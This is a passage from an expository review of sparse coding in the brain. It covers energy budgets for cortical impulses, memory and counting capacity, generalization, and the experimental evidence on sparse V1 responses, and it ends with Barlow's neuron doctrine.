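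Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled this analysis up to human neurons, whose fibres are about 2.5 times as long as those of rodent neurons. He estimated that one impulse uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, with 52% going to currents in receiving neurons and 33% to conduction along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. He then asked how many impulses the cortex's energy supply can sustain.

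| Use of energy in human cortex | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Everything | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Ion pumping, about half of the total | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Resting potentials of neurons and supporting cells | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Left for impulses | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

Pumping out the ions from one impulse takes 2.2 billion ATP molecules, and the cortex has 19 billion neurons. Dividing the remaining energy by these two numbers gives an average of 0.16 impulses per second per neuron. Lennie counted ten impulses in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. The budget would allow one neuron in 312 to fire at that rate if all the others were silent.

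The energy left for impulses is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either have a large effect. If maintaining resting potentials takes 10% more energy than Lennie assumed, the energy left for impulses falls by about a third. His supplement shows that the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 impulses per second if ion pumping uses 40% of the energy and rises to 0.30 if it uses 60%. If several assumptions are all chosen so that impulses use little energy, the rate reaches 0.94, which allows about one neuron in 53 to be strongly active. Lennie's conclusion that few neurons can be strongly active at once still holds under these changes, but his figure of one in 312 is only a rough estimate.

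Firing ten impulses in 200 milliseconds takes a neuron over 100 times as much energy as resting for that time. With that ratio, Levy and Baxter's optimum is about 3% of neurons active, roughly ten times what Lennie's energy budget allows across the whole cortex. Lennie concluded that the brain must direct its energy to the regions that need it. If 3% of the neurons in active regions were firing strongly, less than 10% of the cortex could be active. For visual cortex under strong stimulation, he estimated from the measured rise in glucose consumption that between one neuron in 25 and one in 63 is active at a time. The budget shows how little activity the present energy supply allows, but not why evolution did not provide a larger supply.

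Lennie reports that, under a model like Attwell and Laughlin's, a group of neurons that represents 100 to 1,000 different things would be most energy-efficient with 1% to 4% of its neurons active. We can see why by counting the patterns the group can form if each silent neuron uses 1 unit of energy and each active neuron uses 140 units more, about the ratio implied by Lennie's figures.

| Things to represent | Code | Fraction active | Cost |
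|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 active of 100 | 1% | 240 |
| 100 | 2 active of 15 | 13% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 1 active of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,140 |
| 1,000 | 2 active of 46 | 4% | 326 |
| 1,000 | 3 active of 20 | 15% | 440 |

A local code uses the least energy to represent 100 things, but for 1,000 things it needs so many units that a code with two active units uses less than a third as much energy. The code with the fewest active units is therefore not always the one that uses the least energy.

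Later work lowered the estimated energy use of an impulse. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, from measurements on the squid giant axon, that an impulse lets in four times the minimum number of sodium ions. Recordings from mammalian cortical neurons gave a factor of 1.24. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used this value, which reduced the estimated energy for conducting impulses by 69% and its share of cortical signalling energy from 47% to 21%. Currents at receiving synapses then had the largest share, at 50%.

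This has only a limited effect on the case for sparse coding, because an impulse also causes those synaptic currents. Lennie estimated that conduction uses 0.92 billion of the 2.4 billion ATP molecules consumed per impulse. If the same 69% reduction holds for human neurons, his sustainable rate rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 impulses per second, enough for about one neuron in 230 to be strongly active, and the optimal fraction active stays near 3%.

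Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, an earlier version of the study, gives 0.1 watts for cortical computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. If these figures are right, a code should save energy mainly by sending fewer signals, as a sparse code does.

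### Costs that sparse firing does not remove

Levy and Baxter's optimum depends as much on the energy a silent neuron uses as on the energy an active one uses. In Lennie's budget, 87% of the cortex's energy goes to things other than impulses. If we divide all of this among the neurons, including the energy for supporting cells and general upkeep, an active neuron uses only about 47 times as much energy as a silent one, and the optimum rises to about 6% of neurons active.

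A large population of neurons can use a lot of energy even if few of them are active at once, as the cerebellum shows. Its tiny granule cells outnumber its large output neurons, the Purkinje cells, by 274 to one, and are thought to send them information in a sparse code. Howarth and colleagues estimated that a granule cell uses about a sixtieth as much energy as a Purkinje cell, but that granule cells are so numerous that together they use 67% of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, mostly to maintain their resting potentials. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) also counts the energy used to maintain synapses and ion gradients, in addition to the energy used for signalling.

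Penalizing activity is also not always the best way to save energy in a model. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes networks that learned to use less energy on sequences of inputs, where the energy included both impulses and synaptic transmission. Penalizing the summed input to each unit saved more energy than an L1 penalty on the units' outputs, and this held when the assumed energy per impulse ranged from zero to ten times the standard estimate. The networks saved energy by learning to predict their input and inhibit it. *Temporal smoothness constraints on efficient neurobiological codes imply temporal specialization* (2026) argues that changes in activity may also use energy, and more so in slow circuits. If so, a sparse code whose active units change abruptly would use more energy than its impulse count suggests.

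The best code can also depend on the variable it represents. Because firing rates cannot be negative, brains often split one variable between an ON unit, which signals increases, and an OFF unit, which signals decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) proves for one family of models that the code using the least energy has both kinds of unit when the variable is not very sparse. As the variable gets sparser, the OFF unit covers a smaller range, and past a threshold the best code has only ON units.

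In most of these models somebody has to add the charge for activity by hand. Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, derive one from probability theory. A variational autoencoder is a network that turns each input into probabilities for its hidden units and rebuilds the input from them. Its training objective includes a charge for the information that the hidden units carry about the input. If the units emit random impulse counts of the kind called Poisson, the charge for one unit is

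$$\lambda_0\,(y\ln y-y+1)$$

where λ₀ is the unit's baseline firing rate and y is the factor by which the input changes it. Doubling the rate costs 0.39λ₀, so it is ten times cheaper for a unit with a tenth of the baseline. Giving this charge more weight made the code sparser and reduced the number of impulses. The same change had no effect on a comparison model whose units followed a normal distribution with negative values cut off.

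Vafaii and Yates interpret the charge as metabolic energy use, but the two don't match exactly. If an input leaves a unit's rate unchanged, then y = 1 and the charge is zero, however high the baseline rate. A real neuron that fired constantly at a high rate would use a lot of energy.

Whether sparse firing saves energy in a machine depends on the hardware. According to Vafaii and Yates, conventional computers use a fixed amount of energy for every operation, whatever the numbers are, whereas in "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate neurons, a unit that does not fire uses no energy. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) estimates that a neuromorphic network that rebuilds images from the impulses of retinal cells, with 14.2% of its units firing on average, would use about 70 times less energy for computing than an equivalent conventional network. Sparse firing accounts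 for a factor of 13.6, multiplied by a factor of 5.1 from replacing multiplications with additions. Adding a penalty on firing removed another 21% of the operations, but the similarity between the rebuilt and original images fell from 0.80 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Storing patterns in a memory

An associative memory recalls a stored pattern from a cue, as a few notes can bring back a tune. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) traces the argument that such memories need sparse codes back to a network that Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins proposed in 1969. The network stores pairs of on/off patterns. Every unit of the first pattern has a connection to every unit of the second, and all connections start switched off. Storing a pair switches on the connections between the active units of its two patterns. Given the first pattern, the network recalls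 the second by turning on each output unit that has switched-on connections from all of the first pattern's active units.

Recall fails when other stored pairs have switched on all the connections from the cue to a wrong unit. Suppose both patterns have 1,024 units, with about a million connections between them. If ten units are active in each pattern, a pair switches on 100 connections. After about 7,000 random pairs, half the connections are on. The chance that a wrong unit has all ten of its connections on is then about one in a thousand, so each recall has about one wrong unit. If 512 units are active, a single pair switches on a quarter of all connections, and the network reaches the same error rate after fewer than ten pairs. Günther Palm showed in 1980 that capacity is highest when roughly log₂ n of the n units are active, which is ten for n = 1,024.

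A sparse pattern holds less information than a dense one. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose ten units out of 1,024, so a sparse pattern carries at most about 78 bits, while one with half its units active carries about 1,000. This network still stores far more in total with the sparse code, about 550,000 bits compared with less than 10,000, because dense patterns quickly fill up its connections, which can only be on or off.

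The advantage is smaller when connections can take many values. In 1988 Tsodyks and Feigelman found that the number of patterns such a network can store grows, for small p, roughly in proportion to 1/(p ln(1/p)). Reducing p from 10% to 1% allows five times as many patterns, but each carries about a sixth as much information, so the total hardly changes. In this case, a sparse code is efficient for an animal that needs to remember many separate things in little detail.

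### Counting events

Barlow thought that most learning depends on counting. To learn that thunder follows lightning, for example, an animal would have to register how often each occurs and how often they occur together. In *The limits of counting accuracy in distributed neural representations* (2001), Gardner-Medwin and Barlow asked how well a network can count events when the patterns of neural activity that represent them overlap.

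If each unit tallies how often it has been active, a unit's tally in a local code equals the number of times its object has appeared. In the dense code for eight objects, each unit's tally combines the counts of four objects, and no unit registers a red ball, whose pattern is 000. With a larger population, one can estimate an event's count by averaging the tallies of the units active in its pattern and subtracting the amount that other events should have added by chance. The estimate is still inexact because some events share more units with this one than others do.

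If the patterns are random, there are 1,000 units, and 100 other events have each happened 100 times, the typical error in a count is about 32, whether each pattern has ten active units or 500. Sparse patterns overlap less, but they also have fewer tallies to average, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose each connection counts how often the two units it joins are active together. The typical error in estimating how often an event occurred is then about 21 with 500 active units and only 1.5 with ten. Two units that are active together in one sparse pattern are very rarely active together in another, so their count comes almost entirely from that one event. For comparison, the number of times a random event occurs would vary by about 10 around an average of 100.

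Gardner-Medwin and Barlow measured accuracy by statistical efficiency, where 50% means that the network needs twice as much data as a perfect counter. If the cells store the tallies, the number of events that a network can count at 50% efficiency is smaller than the number of cells. If the connections store them, it is between a tenth and a quarter of the number of connections. Both numbers are far below the number of patterns that the units can represent. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow suggested that rare but important events should activate more cells than common ones, which would make the counts of the rare events more accurate. Sparseness helps counting under particular conditions, but having many units helps in general, which may be one reason why the cortex has so many.

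### Generalizing to new inputs

What an animal learns about one thing should also apply to similar things. Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argue that sparse codes are worse at this kind of generalization, and that neuroscientists had nearly agreed that sparse coding has only benefits. If two similar inputs activate entirely different units, memories of them don't interfere with each other, but nothing learned about the first carries over to the second.

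How serious this is depends on which inputs overlap. In the toy sparse code, the red ball and the red cube share a unit, so learning about redness from the ball carries over to the cube. If units were assigned arbitrarily, learning would spread between unrelated objects. Sparse codes can generalize if similar inputs share units, but a sparser code has fewer units to share and can express fewer degrees of similarity. With ten active units per pattern, for example, two patterns can overlap by only eleven different amounts, from zero to ten units.

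Ramos and colleagues measured how well several methods preserve similarity when they turn images of handwritten digits into codes with 16 active units out of 1,024. They had expected greater sparsity to lose information. Every code had the same number of active units, so by sparsity they meant how evenly a method used its units across all the images. The memory calculations above assume even use. An autoencoder trained by standard deep-learning methods preserved similarity best by some measures, but mainly in versions that used their units unevenly. Random codes used all units evenly but preserved no similarity. Only a network of competing groups of units with a local learning rule came close to that evenness while images of the same digit still shared noticeably more units than images of different digits. Most methods that used their units more evenly were also better at giving images of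 the same digit neighbouring codes. The comparison used only 1,000 simple images, and it does not test whether sparser codes generalize worse or save energy, because every code had the same number of active units.

Spanne and Jörntell also object that a brain can learn quickly and remember a lot without very sparse activity. They point to inhibitory neurons and to silent synapses, which are connections that transmit no signal. If most of a neuron's incoming connections are silent, only a few of the active units affect it, even when activity across the population is fairly dense. Different neurons can then respond to different parts of the same dense pattern, which reduces interference between what they learn. Silent synapses also save energy. Howarth and colleagues assumed that 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells are silent after learning, and calculated that if all of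 these synapses were active, the cerebellar cortex would use 38% more energy for signalling.

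## Whether the cortex uses sparse codes, and whether it aims at them

The benefits of sparse codes matter for neuroscience only if the cortex uses such codes. The claim that it does can mean that cortical neurons rarely fire strongly. It can also mean that responses are selective, with each neuron responding to few inputs and different inputs activating different neurons. Or it can mean that evolution, development or learning optimizes the circuit to represent its input with little activity.

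Evidence for one of these claims may be only weak evidence for the others. If the same few neurons fire for every image, as in code B of the earlier example, firing is rare but the population is not selective. Finding selective neurons also does not show that the cortex is optimized for sparseness, because almost any local filter gives many weak responses and a few strong ones to natural images.

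### How rarely neurons fire

Most recordings of single cortical neurons come from fine metal electrodes that pick up the impulses of nearby cells. An experimenter can only find a cell this way if it fires, and in practice looks for cells with large, frequent impulses. This bias makes cortical activity look less sparse than it is. Suppose that 10 of the 100 neurons near an electrode respond to a sound and the other 90 are almost silent. If the experimenter finds all 10 responsive cells but only 10 of the others, half the sample responds, although the true share is a tenth.

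In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) included quiet neurons in their sample by touching the tip of a glass pipette to one neuron at a time, which works whether or not the neuron is firing. They played the same tones, sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds to neurons in awake rats. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of the neurons raised their firing rate by more than 20 impulses per second, which amounts to one extra impulse in the window. Half of the neurons did not respond detectably to any of the sounds. Of the 145 neurons tested with moderately loud tones, 23 produced half of the spontaneous impulses. The quiet neurons were not damaged, since most could fire two impulses within 10 milliseconds. Some of them might have responded strongly to sounds that the experimenters did not play.

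Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed such measurements across the primary sensory areas and also found that a minority of neurons produce most of the impulses. Neurons in the middle and deep layers fire most, while those in the superficial layers fire much less often and some are silent. But the voltage of the superficial neurons changes constantly below the level that triggers an impulse, and Barth and Poulet call this activity "decidedly non-sparse". These neurons therefore turn dense input into sparse output. The synaptic currents behind the voltage changes still use energy, so sparse firing saves energy mostly in the output fibres and in the neurons that receive the impulses.

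The lowest estimate for V1 comes from the superficial layers. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) recorded about 1,000 neurons at once in each of two awake macaques looking at 2,250 patches of natural scenes. They used a microscope to track a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires. On average, 6.0 of 1,225 neurons (about 0.5%) in one monkey and 4.1 of 982 (about 0.4%) in the other responded to a patch at more than half of their own strongest response. Most neurons responded strongly to at least one patch.

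The average neuron responded at more than half its peak to 11 patches in one monkey and 9.3 in the other, again about 0.5% and 0.4% of the total. Tang and colleagues present this as a demonstration that population and lifetime sparseness are comparable, but the average percentages have to match because, once every response is classed as strong or not strong, both equal the number of strong responses divided by the number of all responses.

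The percentage also depends on how many images the experimenters show, because showing more images reveals a higher peak. If a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, it exceeds half its peak response for about 9% of 100 images but only about 2% of 2,250 images. The macaque neurons were roughly four times sparser than that, at 0.5%, but this figure is not comparable with results from smaller image sets, or with Lennie's energy budget, which counts neurons by their absolute firing rate.

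Weaker responses also carried information. Tang and colleagues trained a program to identify which of the 2,250 patches a monkey was seeing. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by guessing. With only the strongest 0.5%, it was right 28% and 21% of the time. To get within 1% of its full performance, it needed the strongest 40% for the first monkey and 30% for the second. If later stages of the brain use these weaker responses, the code they use is much less sparse than the 0.5% figure suggests.

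In *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) found that neurons in three visual areas of macaques fired at rates above theorists' energy limits during a demanding visual task. Still, there is good evidence that few neurons fire strongly at once, particularly in the superficial layers. How few depends on the layer, the threshold for strong firing and the method of recording.

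### What natural scenes do to V1 responses

The best-known evidence for selective responses to natural scenes comes from Vinje and Gallant, who recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. To imitate what reaches a receptive field as an animal looks around, they moved a window across a photograph along a simulated path of eye movements, stopping for about a third of a second at each point. They showed the contents of the window as a movie while the monkeys kept their eyes still. The window was one to four times as wide as the neuron's receptive field.

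| Width of movie, in receptive fields | Mean sparseness (S) | S after averaging within each stop | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 10.2 |

The larger movies add light only outside the receptive field, where light alone does not make the neuron fire but can change its response to what is inside. Vinje and Gallant analysed 36 neurons in more detail and found that the surroundings significantly altered the response in 29% of movie frames, with suppression about 4.5 times as common as excitation. Zhu and Rozell later obtained this kind of effect from competing units in a sparse coding network.

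The responses of different neurons also became less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a movie as a list of numbers and calculated the angle between the lists for pairs of neurons. At 0° the two neurons' responses are proportional, and at 90° the neurons never fire in the same frame. The average angle rose from 51° to 67° as the movies grew from one to four receptive fields.

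Vinje and Gallant concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the sparse structure of natural scenes. Their data support the claim that the code is sparse better than the claim that it is matched to natural scenes. In a control with 22 neurons, they replaced the natural movies with rapid sequences of random gratings, and sparseness did not differ significantly. A neuron that prefers one orientation will respond to only a few gratings in a random sequence, so its selectivity is enough to give a high sparseness score. They suggest that the edges and stripes in both kinds of stimulus might cause the sparseness.

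The values are also moderate. An on/off neuron with a sparseness of 62% would be active in 38% of the frames. An exponential distribution of firing rates gives a sparseness of 50%, and the largest movies gave 62% when measured for each frame and 45% when averaged over each stop. An exponential distribution carries the most information for a given average firing rate, so a neuron could have one without any pressure to be sparser. Willmore and colleagues found that exponential distributions describe responses well in V1 and in two later areas, V2 and V4. They also found that lifetime sparseness does not rise from one area to the next, although one might expect it to if each stage of the visual system served to increase it.

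Vinje and Gallant recorded the neurons one at a time, so they could not count how many responded to the same image. They measured population sparseness by the kurtosis of all responses pooled together, which also rises if a few neurons fire much more than the others.

Experiments in cats have also found that natural scenes covering a wide area make responses sparser. But *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports that this may hold only for excitatory neurons, since one study found the opposite in inhibitory ones. It also reports no known strong evidence for sparse responses in the visual cortex of rodents. Later, *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* described sparse responses to natural images in mice, although the animals were anaesthetised.

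### Whether different images activate different neurons

To test how far different stimuli activate different neurons, Lehky and colleagues reanalysed 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex. For each pair of stimuli, they calculated the correlation between the population's responses to the two, then averaged over all pairs to get what they called the pseudosparseness index. The index would be 0 if every stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, and 1 if the same neurons always responded in the same proportions.

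The index was between 0.59 and 0.98 in every set. For V1 it was 0.72 for both gratings and natural images. In one monkey, Lehky and colleagues compared each neuron's average response to all the gratings with its average response to all the natural images. The correlation across neurons was 0.987, so the neurons that fired most for gratings also fired most for natural images.

Lehky and colleagues traced much of this to differences in neurons' baseline rates, meaning how fast they fire when nothing in particular drives them. In their model population, the index was 0.74 when baselines varied between neurons and 0.33 when all baselines were the same.

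| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Image A | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Image B | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The correlation between the responses to A and B is 0.71, close to the V1 value. But each image changes the activity of just one neuron, and a different one each time, so the code is sparse in its changes from baseline, although not in its total activity.

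Whether baseline impulses should count depends on the benefit one has in mind. For saving energy they should, because they use as much energy as any others. For reading the code, a steady baseline is only a small obstacle, since a downstream neuron could offset it with a higher threshold. Lehky and colleagues warn that subtracting each neuron's mean makes the index artificially low, and they conclude that earlier reports of sparse coding need reconsidering. Their own data are also limited, since the V1 recordings came from anaesthetised monkeys and several of the data sets for other areas used only eight stimuli, which their model predicts would raise the index.

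This also helps explain how Tang and colleagues found such sparse responses in the same area. They measured each neuron's change in brightness relative to its own baseline, then compared that change with the neuron's own peak, so differences in baseline between neurons hardly affect their result.

Recent recordings suggest that high baselines have a use. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*) recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques looked at thousands of natural images. They trained deep networks to predict each neuron's responses, kept the neurons whose responses the networks predicted well, and used the networks to calculate those neurons' responses to 1.2 million images.

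Neurons in both areas covered the full range of sparseness, from cells that stayed nearly silent for most images to cells that gave graded responses to nearly all of them. Neurons with higher baselines tended to be less sparse. Many of the less sparse neurons fired above their baseline for one kind of feature and below it for another. In V4, the similarity of an image to a neuron's most and least activating images explained 23% of the variation in its predicted activity for the less sparse neurons and 13% for the sparse ones. Karantzas and colleagues found the same general pattern in three mouse visual areas.

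A neuron that can signal by becoming either more or less active uses more of its range, much as Laughlin's fly cells do, and can carry more information than one that is usually silent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all of V1 forms a sparse code. However, Karantzas and colleagues used probes that detect impulses from outside the cells, so they probably missed many quiet neurons. Their probes also ran through the depth of the cortex, while Tang and colleagues imaged one superficial layer. Some V1 cells could therefore use a sparse code while others do not.

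### How many dimensions the responses have

Recordings from thousands of neurons can also show how many independent patterns of activity a population uses. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed natural images to awake mice and applied principal components analysis to the responses of about 10,000 V1 neurons. The variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n. The same relation held after they whitened the images, so it did not come simply from the 1/f² power spectrum of natural scenes.

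With 1,000 components that follow this rule, the first ten account for about 39% of the variance. If 1,000 units were uncorrelated and equally variable, as in an ideal sparse-distributed code, any ten components would account for 1%. In a code like code B, where one pattern of activity grows and shrinks, a single component would account for all the variance. The mouse responses lie between these extremes. Stringer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a high-dimensional, uncorrelated code is the most efficient, but a lower-dimensional, correlated code is more robust.

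Later work disagrees about the details. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar rule for macaque V1, but based on only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) applied new statistical methods to mouse V1 and found that the variance follows two power laws, with a steeper one for the later components. By this estimate, the responses have far fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues thought. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, argue that the original 1/n rule is the best compromise between energy use and accurate coding.

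We can't tell whether a code is sparse from its number of dimensions. In the earlier example of independent causes, the two pairs of units have the same principal component variances, but one pair is much sparser. So Stringer's result is evidence against the idea that V1 neurons are uncorrelated, but it does not show how many of them respond to each image. However, Beyeler and colleagues cite studies of mice and monkeys that suggest V1 responses are neither sparse nor low-dimensional.

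### Sparseness during development and under anaesthesia

Even if V1 responses are sparse, we cannot tell from a single measurement whether the circuit aims at sparseness, because we have no value to compare it with. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, therefore examined how sparseness changes with age and anaesthesia. They reasoned that if the cortex learns a sparse code from experience, its activity should become sparser as an animal grows up. If the circuit works to keep activity sparse, its responses should also be sparser when the animal is awake than when anaesthesia disrupts the circuit.

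They checked the first prediction by training a sparse coding model with 48 units on patches of natural images. Sparseness rose throughout training. They then analysed recordings from the primary visual cortex of 15 awake ferrets, aged from about 30 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Each animal watched a natural movie, the trailer for *The Matrix*. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. The activity at different electrodes also became more dependent, which is the opposite of what one expects from a code that reduces redundancy.

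The second prediction depends on the competition between units. In the earlier one-pixel example, inhibition kept the first unit silent while the second was active. If we halve that inhibition, the first unit settles at about 1.19 and the second at about 0.98. Both then represent the same pixel, and together they overshoot its brightness. Berkes and colleagues found that weakening the connections between units in their trained model reduced every measure of sparseness.

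They assumed that the anaesthetic isoflurane leaves the main visual input to the cortex fairly intact but disrupts signals within the cortex and from higher areas, as several studies of anaesthesia had found. They recorded from three rats watching a film of a walk in the woods, first awake and then at four depths of anaesthesia. To check that the visual signal still reached the cortex, they flashed the whole screen regularly and found that the signal-to-noise ratio did not fall significantly. All three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened.

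Berkes and colleagues concluded that the high sparseness others had reported was most likely a side effect of selective neurons, or an overestimate caused by anaesthesia. Most earlier studies had used anaesthesia, although Vinje and Gallant's monkeys were awake. Berkes and colleagues suggested that V1 combines its visual input with signals from neighbouring neurons and higher areas to resolve ambiguities, which would make activity denser and more correlated.

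There is a problem with how these experiments measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues counted impulses in intervals of 10 milliseconds for the ferrets and 25 for the rats, and with such short intervals the result depends on the firing rate. Suppose a neuron ignores the image and fires at random, with an average of μ impulses per interval. For Poisson counts, the mean square is μ + μ², so

$$S = 1-\frac{\mu^2}{\mu+\mu^2} = \frac{1}{1+\mu}$$

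At 20 impulses per second, μ is 0.5 in a 25-millisecond interval and S is 0.67. If the anaesthetic halves the firing rate, S rises to 0.80, although the neuron is no more selective than before. Scaling every response equally would leave S unchanged, but impulse counts are whole numbers, so halving the firing rate does not halve each count. Berkes and colleagues report that firing rates fell as anaesthesia deepened, so this could account for some of the increase in sparseness. If the ferrets' firing rates rose with age, it could also account for some of the decrease with age.

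The rat experiment has other weaknesses. It used only 39 recorded units, most of which combined impulses from several neurons. Berkes and colleagues also observed that under deep anaesthesia the cortex was mostly silent, with occasional large bursts. This pattern raises lifetime sparseness regardless of what the animal sees.

### The reply about development

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, accepted the ferret data but disputed the prediction. They used SAILnet, the spiking network described earlier. Its target firing rate and other settings determine how sparse the network is after training, but not at the start.

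Zylberberg and DeWeese trained 250 units twice on natural images, with the same settings but different starting states. In one run, the thresholds started high and the inhibition strong, so the units hardly fired, and sparseness fell as training lowered the thresholds. In the other run, both started low, and sparseness rose. The two runs ended at similar levels of sparseness and matched macaque receptive fields equally well. To imitate the ferret recordings, they added up the activity of random groups of eight units, but single units gave similar results.

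They also got both trends with Olshausen and Field's 1996 model by changing only the strength of the random patterns in the starting dictionary. If the patterns are weak, a unit needs a large coefficient to contribute anything, and the penalty on large coefficients keeps most units silent. As training strengthens the patterns, more units can contribute, and sparseness falls. If the starting patterns are strong, sparseness rises during training.

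The reply shows that a decrease in sparseness during development does not rule out sparse coding, but it does not show that ferrets develop in the way it proposes. To test that, we would need to know whether the cortex of a young ferret has higher thresholds or stronger inhibition than that of an adult. The explanation also makes the theory harder to test, because a sparse coding model can now accommodate either an increase or a decrease in sparseness.

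The reply also does not explain why the ferrets' neurons became more dependent on one another. The inhibition that SAILnet learns should reduce this dependence. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the finding conflicts with the usual arguments about redundancy and may favour theories in which V1 learns a statistical model of its surroundings.

The reply also leaves the anaesthesia result unexplained. A starting state can affect the course of learning, but the rats were adults, and the anaesthetic changed their activity within a single recording session. Zylberberg and DeWeese mention the difference between awake and anaesthetised V1 only as a possible further challenge. A defender of sparse coding would have to argue that anaesthesia is a poor way to weaken competition. Some evidence supports this. Hentschke and colleagues, whom Berkes and colleagues cite, found that sedative doses of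 gases like isoflurane strongly reduce firing in the cortex and increase inhibition, whereas the model weakened the inhibition between units. If isoflurane mainly makes neurons harder to excite, sparse coding no longer predicts that it would make activity denser.

Another comparison within awake animals supports the opposite conclusion. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports that V1 neurons responded more strongly, and to fewer image patches, when animals actively looked around an image than when the image was flashed in front of them. This fits the prediction that responses are sparsest in the circuit's normal working state, though the result concerns only lifetime sparseness.

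### What would separate optimized from incidental sparseness

Neither the level of sparseness nor its trend over time can show whether sparseness is a goal. Testing predictions about which features neurons respond to would be more useful. *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4* (Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues, 2011) compared simulated V4 neurons with recorded ones. Without a strong sparseness constraint, most simulated neurons preferred gently curved contours. Strengthening the constraint shifted their preferences towards the sharp curves that the recorded neurons preferred. This is better evidence for optimization than a high value of S, but a constraint other than sparseness might produce the same shift, as happened with the edge-like fields of V1.

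A more direct test would weaken only the inhibition between V1 neurons with similar receptive fields, without changing the animal's general state. If that inhibition keeps the code sparse, neurons that were silent for an image should start responding to features that other neurons already represent, as both units did in the one-pixel example, and sparseness should fall even after correcting for the change in firing rate. If sparseness is a by-product of selective filters, mostly the same neurons should respond, only more strongly. A fall in sparseness would establish that competition produces the sparse activity, but the competition might still serve some other purpose, such as adjusting V1's responses to contrast.

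One could test whether sparseness itself is the goal by raising animals on images for which sparseness and independence favour different codes. Suppose every image has a bar at each of two nearby places, and each bar is bright or dark equally often, independently of the other. A code with a unit for each kind of bar at each place has four units, two of which are active for every image. A code with a unit for each combination of bars also has four units, but only one is active for each image. The combination code is sparser, while the code for separate bars follows the independent causes. Cells that preferred particular combinations would be evidence that V1 optimises for sparseness, and cells that responded to one bar regardless of the other would be evidence against it. V1 neurons already have oriented fields before the eyes open, so the experiment could only detect a shift in their preferences,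 as the stripe-rearing experiments did.

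## When a single unit can be said to stand for something

A neuron can be selective without standing for anything a person could name. It might respond to only one picture in a hundred, and those pictures might have nothing recognisable in common. Sparseness alone therefore doesn't show that the units of a code are meaningful. In his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow gave a separate argument that they are.

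### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Barlow set out his view as five "dogmas". The first was about method. To explain perception, he thought, one should study single neurons and their effects on one another, rather than larger or smaller structures. The other four describe the code:

- The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.
- Each neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Experience and development match these features to redundant patterns in the input.
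- Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many. Each of them stands for an event about as complex as a word names.
- The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

In 1961 Barlow had used redundancy to explain how a relay can save impulses. Now he also used it to explain what an impulse means. If only a few neurons are active, each has to account for a large part of the scene. A neuron's pattern can do that in many scenes only if its parts often occur together, as two eyes, a nose and a mouth do. People also tend to name things whose parts occur together, so the neurons' features should resemble things that have names. This last step is the weakest, because the patterns that are most efficient to encode need not be the ones people have found useful to name.

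The doctrine is easy to confuse with the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The name comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969, in which a surgeon removes the several thousand neurons that represent a patient's mother, then moves on to grandmothers. According to *Horace Barlow* (2021), an article about his work, Barlow argued against "pontifical cells", single neurons that each encode the percept of a unique object. He preferred a "college of cardinals", in which a few neurons together represent what the animal perceives. For the eight toy objects, the grandmother view corresponds to the local code, which has one unit for a red ball. Barlow's view is closer to the sparse code, in which the units for "red" and "ball" are active together.

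### Concept cells

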